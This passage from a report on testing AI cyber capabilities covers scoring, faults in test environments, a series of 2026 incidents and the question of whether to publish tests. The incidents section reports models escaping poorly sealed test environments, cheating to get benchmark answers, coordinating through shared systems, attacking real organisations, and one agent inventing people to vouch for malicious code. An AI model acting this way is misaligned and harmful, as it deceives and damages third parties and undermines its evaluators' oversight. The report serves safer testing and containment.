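| Number of attempts | Up to 10 | The estimate became more certain up to about the fifth attempt |
| Instructions | Two versions that asked for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |
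| Tools | Removing the command-line or the Python tool | No significant effect, but much higher token use |

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. Seah and colleagues mistakenly say in their key findings that high temperatures hurt Model F and left Model E largely unaffected, which contradicts their analysis.

The result on token limits seems to conflict with AISI's advice to use large budgets, probably because the models differ. Model E solved only about a tenth of Cybench and Model F slightly less, whereas later models have solved nearly all of it. Model E used up its tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it often used them to repeat a plan that had already failed. A stronger model can make better use of a larger budget. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend checking at what budget a comparable model stops improving, instead of adopting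 a standard limit.

The exercise also showed how much a model's score depends on the way testers count successes. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. It would get credit for all 45 if one success were enough, as on PACEbench, but only partial credit if the testers averaged its attempts.

Some attempts failed because of mistakes in the test setup. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. Seah and colleagues recommend trying out settings on a few tasks first and confirming that every task is solvable. They also suggest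 considering whether to leave out results from tasks that repeatedly fail because of such faults.

### Tests that turned into attacks

To find out the most a model can do, testers give it a difficult goal and plenty of time, and often switch off its safeguards. Some also give it internet access, since a real attacker would have it. If the test environment isn't properly sealed, the model can attack someone outside the test. This happened at several organisations in the summer of 2026.

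OpenAI's models showed warning signs before they broke into Hugging Face in July to get the answers to a test. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had received accidentally impossible tasks weeks earlier and used shared systems to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage. It repaired the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their means of communication, which they later used during the attack. OpenAI tightened its controls much further after the break-in.

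On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A Meta model also left a test environment and hacked a real company, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

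On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. It had run a cyber range 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. Agents took 19 such actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

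AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible within the rules. AISI thinks that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. In an earlier AISI test that was accidentally impossible, a model tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems from outside. Checking that every task can be solved therefore makes tests safer as well as more accurate.

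The case of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, was less serious. An American company, Frontier Security, was testing the model with AISI's software and accidentally left outbound internet access open. Kimi K3 used that access to find the answers online, but did not attack anyone. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the model as having bypassed an AISI sandbox, or sealed test environment, though AISI did not run the test.

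Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* reports that Frontier blames the model's lack of guardrails for the incident, while AISI blames the tester's configuration. Both probably contributed, but the tester controlled only the configuration. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the lack of guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". That seems too strong, since missing guardrails make a model easier to misuse but not more skilled at hacking.

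After these incidents, testers began to require a reason for internet access instead of allowing it by default. AISI is adding finer controls on network traffic, monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Frontier recommends blocking all connections except the few a test needs, and auditing the model's actions as well as its answer.

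Testing models without internet access is safer but may lower their scores. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts in the joint exercise found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few of the easy ones. The testers had classed a task as hard if models usually failed it, so some tasks may have been hard only because the models couldn't get something they needed. Testers can partly avoid this by putting the necessary files and tools on the test machine beforehand, but they can't anticipate everything a resourceful attacker might download.

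### Whether to publish the tests

Other researchers can check a result properly only if they can see the tasks, but publishing a task makes it less useful. Later models may be trained on its solution, and an agent with internet access may find it. The public set that Lee and colleagues used came with a software package containing every answer, and one of their agents installed the package and read the answer to its task. Publishing working exploits can also help attackers.

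Keeping tests secret makes mistakes harder to find. A review cited in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* found that most research on AI hacking systems reports little beyond the number of successes, in set-ups too different to compare. Readers could spot the contradictions in PACEbench and the joint exercise because the testers published detailed results. But the testers in the joint exercise didn't name the two models they used, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly.

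Live competitions solve part of the problem. Lee and colleagues published their testing software but relied on new tasks, which models could not have seen in training. Players may publish solutions after a competition, though, so another team can't repeat the test on equal terms or fairly compare a later model with an earlier one.

Publication is easier to justify when testers need the material to protect themselves. AISI open-sourced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of its test environment. The tests run inside a second sealed environment in case the agent succeeds. Other testers can use the benchmark to find weaknesses in their own containment, although a developer could also use it to train a model to escape.

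CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an audit, but no instructions that would enable misuse. This is difficult with the record of a successful attack, because the details that prove the model succeeded legitimately also show how to carry out the attack. One compromise is to show the full record only to an outside reviewer, who then publishes the conclusions. AISI plans to have METR review its July incident independently. Readers would have to trust METR's judgement, but METR did not run the test and has less reason than AISI to overlook the test's faults.
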